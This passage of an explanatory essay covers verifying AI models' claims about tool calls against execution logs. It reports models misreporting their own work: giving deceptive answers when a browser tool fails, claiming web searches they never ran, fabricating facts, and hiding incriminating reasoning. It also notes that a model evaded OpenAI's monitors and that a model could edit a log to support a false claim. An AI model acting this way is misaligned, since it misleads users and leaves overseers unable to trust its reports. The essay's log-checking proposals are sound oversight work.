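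A newer model that deceives less often in ordinary use may still deceive about as often when a tool breaks. In another of OpenAI's tests, the questions required a web search but every call to the browser returned an error. GPT-5.1 gave a deceptive answer 9.4% of the time and GPT-5.2 9.1% of the time, although GPT-5.2's rate in ordinary use was almost four fifths lower than GPT-5.1's.

A developer's instructions can make this worse. In a related test, OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts. GPT-5.2 still answered in 54% of cases, and in 88.8% when the prompt had strict output requirements, such as replying only with an integer. A model that may reply only with an integer cannot say that the image is missing. The same would apply to a failed tool call, so a required format should include a way to report that there is no result.

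### Checking a claim against the log

Recognising calculator hacking requires comparing how the model used the browser with what it said it did. The reply contains only the model's description, but the software that ran the tool produces a record of the call that doesn't depend on that description. Checking Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 took laborious tracing inside the network, whereas anyone can read `6574 * 150` in a log and see that it isn't a search.

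The record of each tool call has to include its arguments. OpenTelemetry's default settings leave them out, so a calculation in the browser would look just like a real search, and the false claim of having searched would go undetected.

Other kinds of deception are harder to check because no tool was involved. Williams and colleagues count a fact as fabricated if the model presents it as true after indicating in its written reasoning that it isn't. This test depends on the reasoning, which may become less useful as evidence. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning. It also sometimes succeeded in evading OpenAI's monitors when told to.

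In the same report's replay of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI presents this as an improvement in behaviour, and its other tests also suggest one. But if the monitors rely partly on the model's reasoning, the number of flags could also fall because that reasoning reveals less. A claim to have run a program can be checked without relying on the model's reasoning, by looking for the run in the log.

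Here is how the comparison would work for a few common claims:

| Claim in the reply | What the log should contain | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "I ran the code" | A run of that code | Whether the code answers the question |
| "The calculator returned 60,033,768" | A calculator result with those digits | Whether it received the right numbers |
| "I looked up today's exchange rate" | A search for that rate | Whether the rate in the answer came from the search |
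| "I'm working on it in the background" | A job still in progress | Whether the job is the one the user asked for |

If the model had no tool for running code in that conversation, the first claim is false, and nobody needs to read the individual entries. Ordinary code can also check the second claim by comparing digits. Vaguer claims are harder to check, because "I looked into this" could mean a search or only some reasoning. A language model could translate such sentences into specific claims for the code to check, but it could mistranslate them, as in the example of Amazon's parental leave policy.

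The log must also be complete, and the model must not be able to edit it. If the log shows a program but not the calls the program made, a true claim about one of those calls will look false. A model with edit access could change the log to support a false claim.

### Calls that have no effect on the answer

Suppose the model does search for the exchange rate and finds 160, but then multiplies by 150, the rate it has memorized. Its claim to have searched is true and can be checked in the log, but the answer is as wrong as before. A log can show that a program ran without showing whether its result affected the answer. GPT-4o's needless call to `add` in Wittmann's tutorial was similar.

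For the exchange rate, an investigator could compare the rate in the calculation with the rate in the search result, since the log shows both and they don't match. When the model calculates without a tool, or the answer is a paragraph of prose, it's better to change the tool's result and have the model answer again. If the search result changes from 160 to 170, an answer that uses it should rise from 1,051,840 to 1,117,580 yen. If the answer stays at 986,100, the model isn't using the search result.

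This test works less well for a calculator. A strong model might recognise an altered product as wrong and give the correct one, as a user would want, so its answer would stay the same even if it normally relies on the tool. Answers also vary between attempts, so the investigator has to run both versions several times. This makes the test more suitable for evaluating a model before release than for checking every reply.

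If ordinary code copies the rate from the search result into the multiplication, the model can't use 150 instead. But this works only for steps the developer can plan in advance, and the code still has to pick the right number from the page.

For everything else, the account of what the system did should come from the log, not from the model, and ordinary code can print it under each answer. In the first version of the exchange-rate example, the line would read "Calculated 6574 × 150. No web search." The user could then see that the rate didn't come from the web, whatever the model had written above it. The hospital's dosing assistant could show the weight that the calculator received and the record it came from, so that a nurse can check both against the patient.
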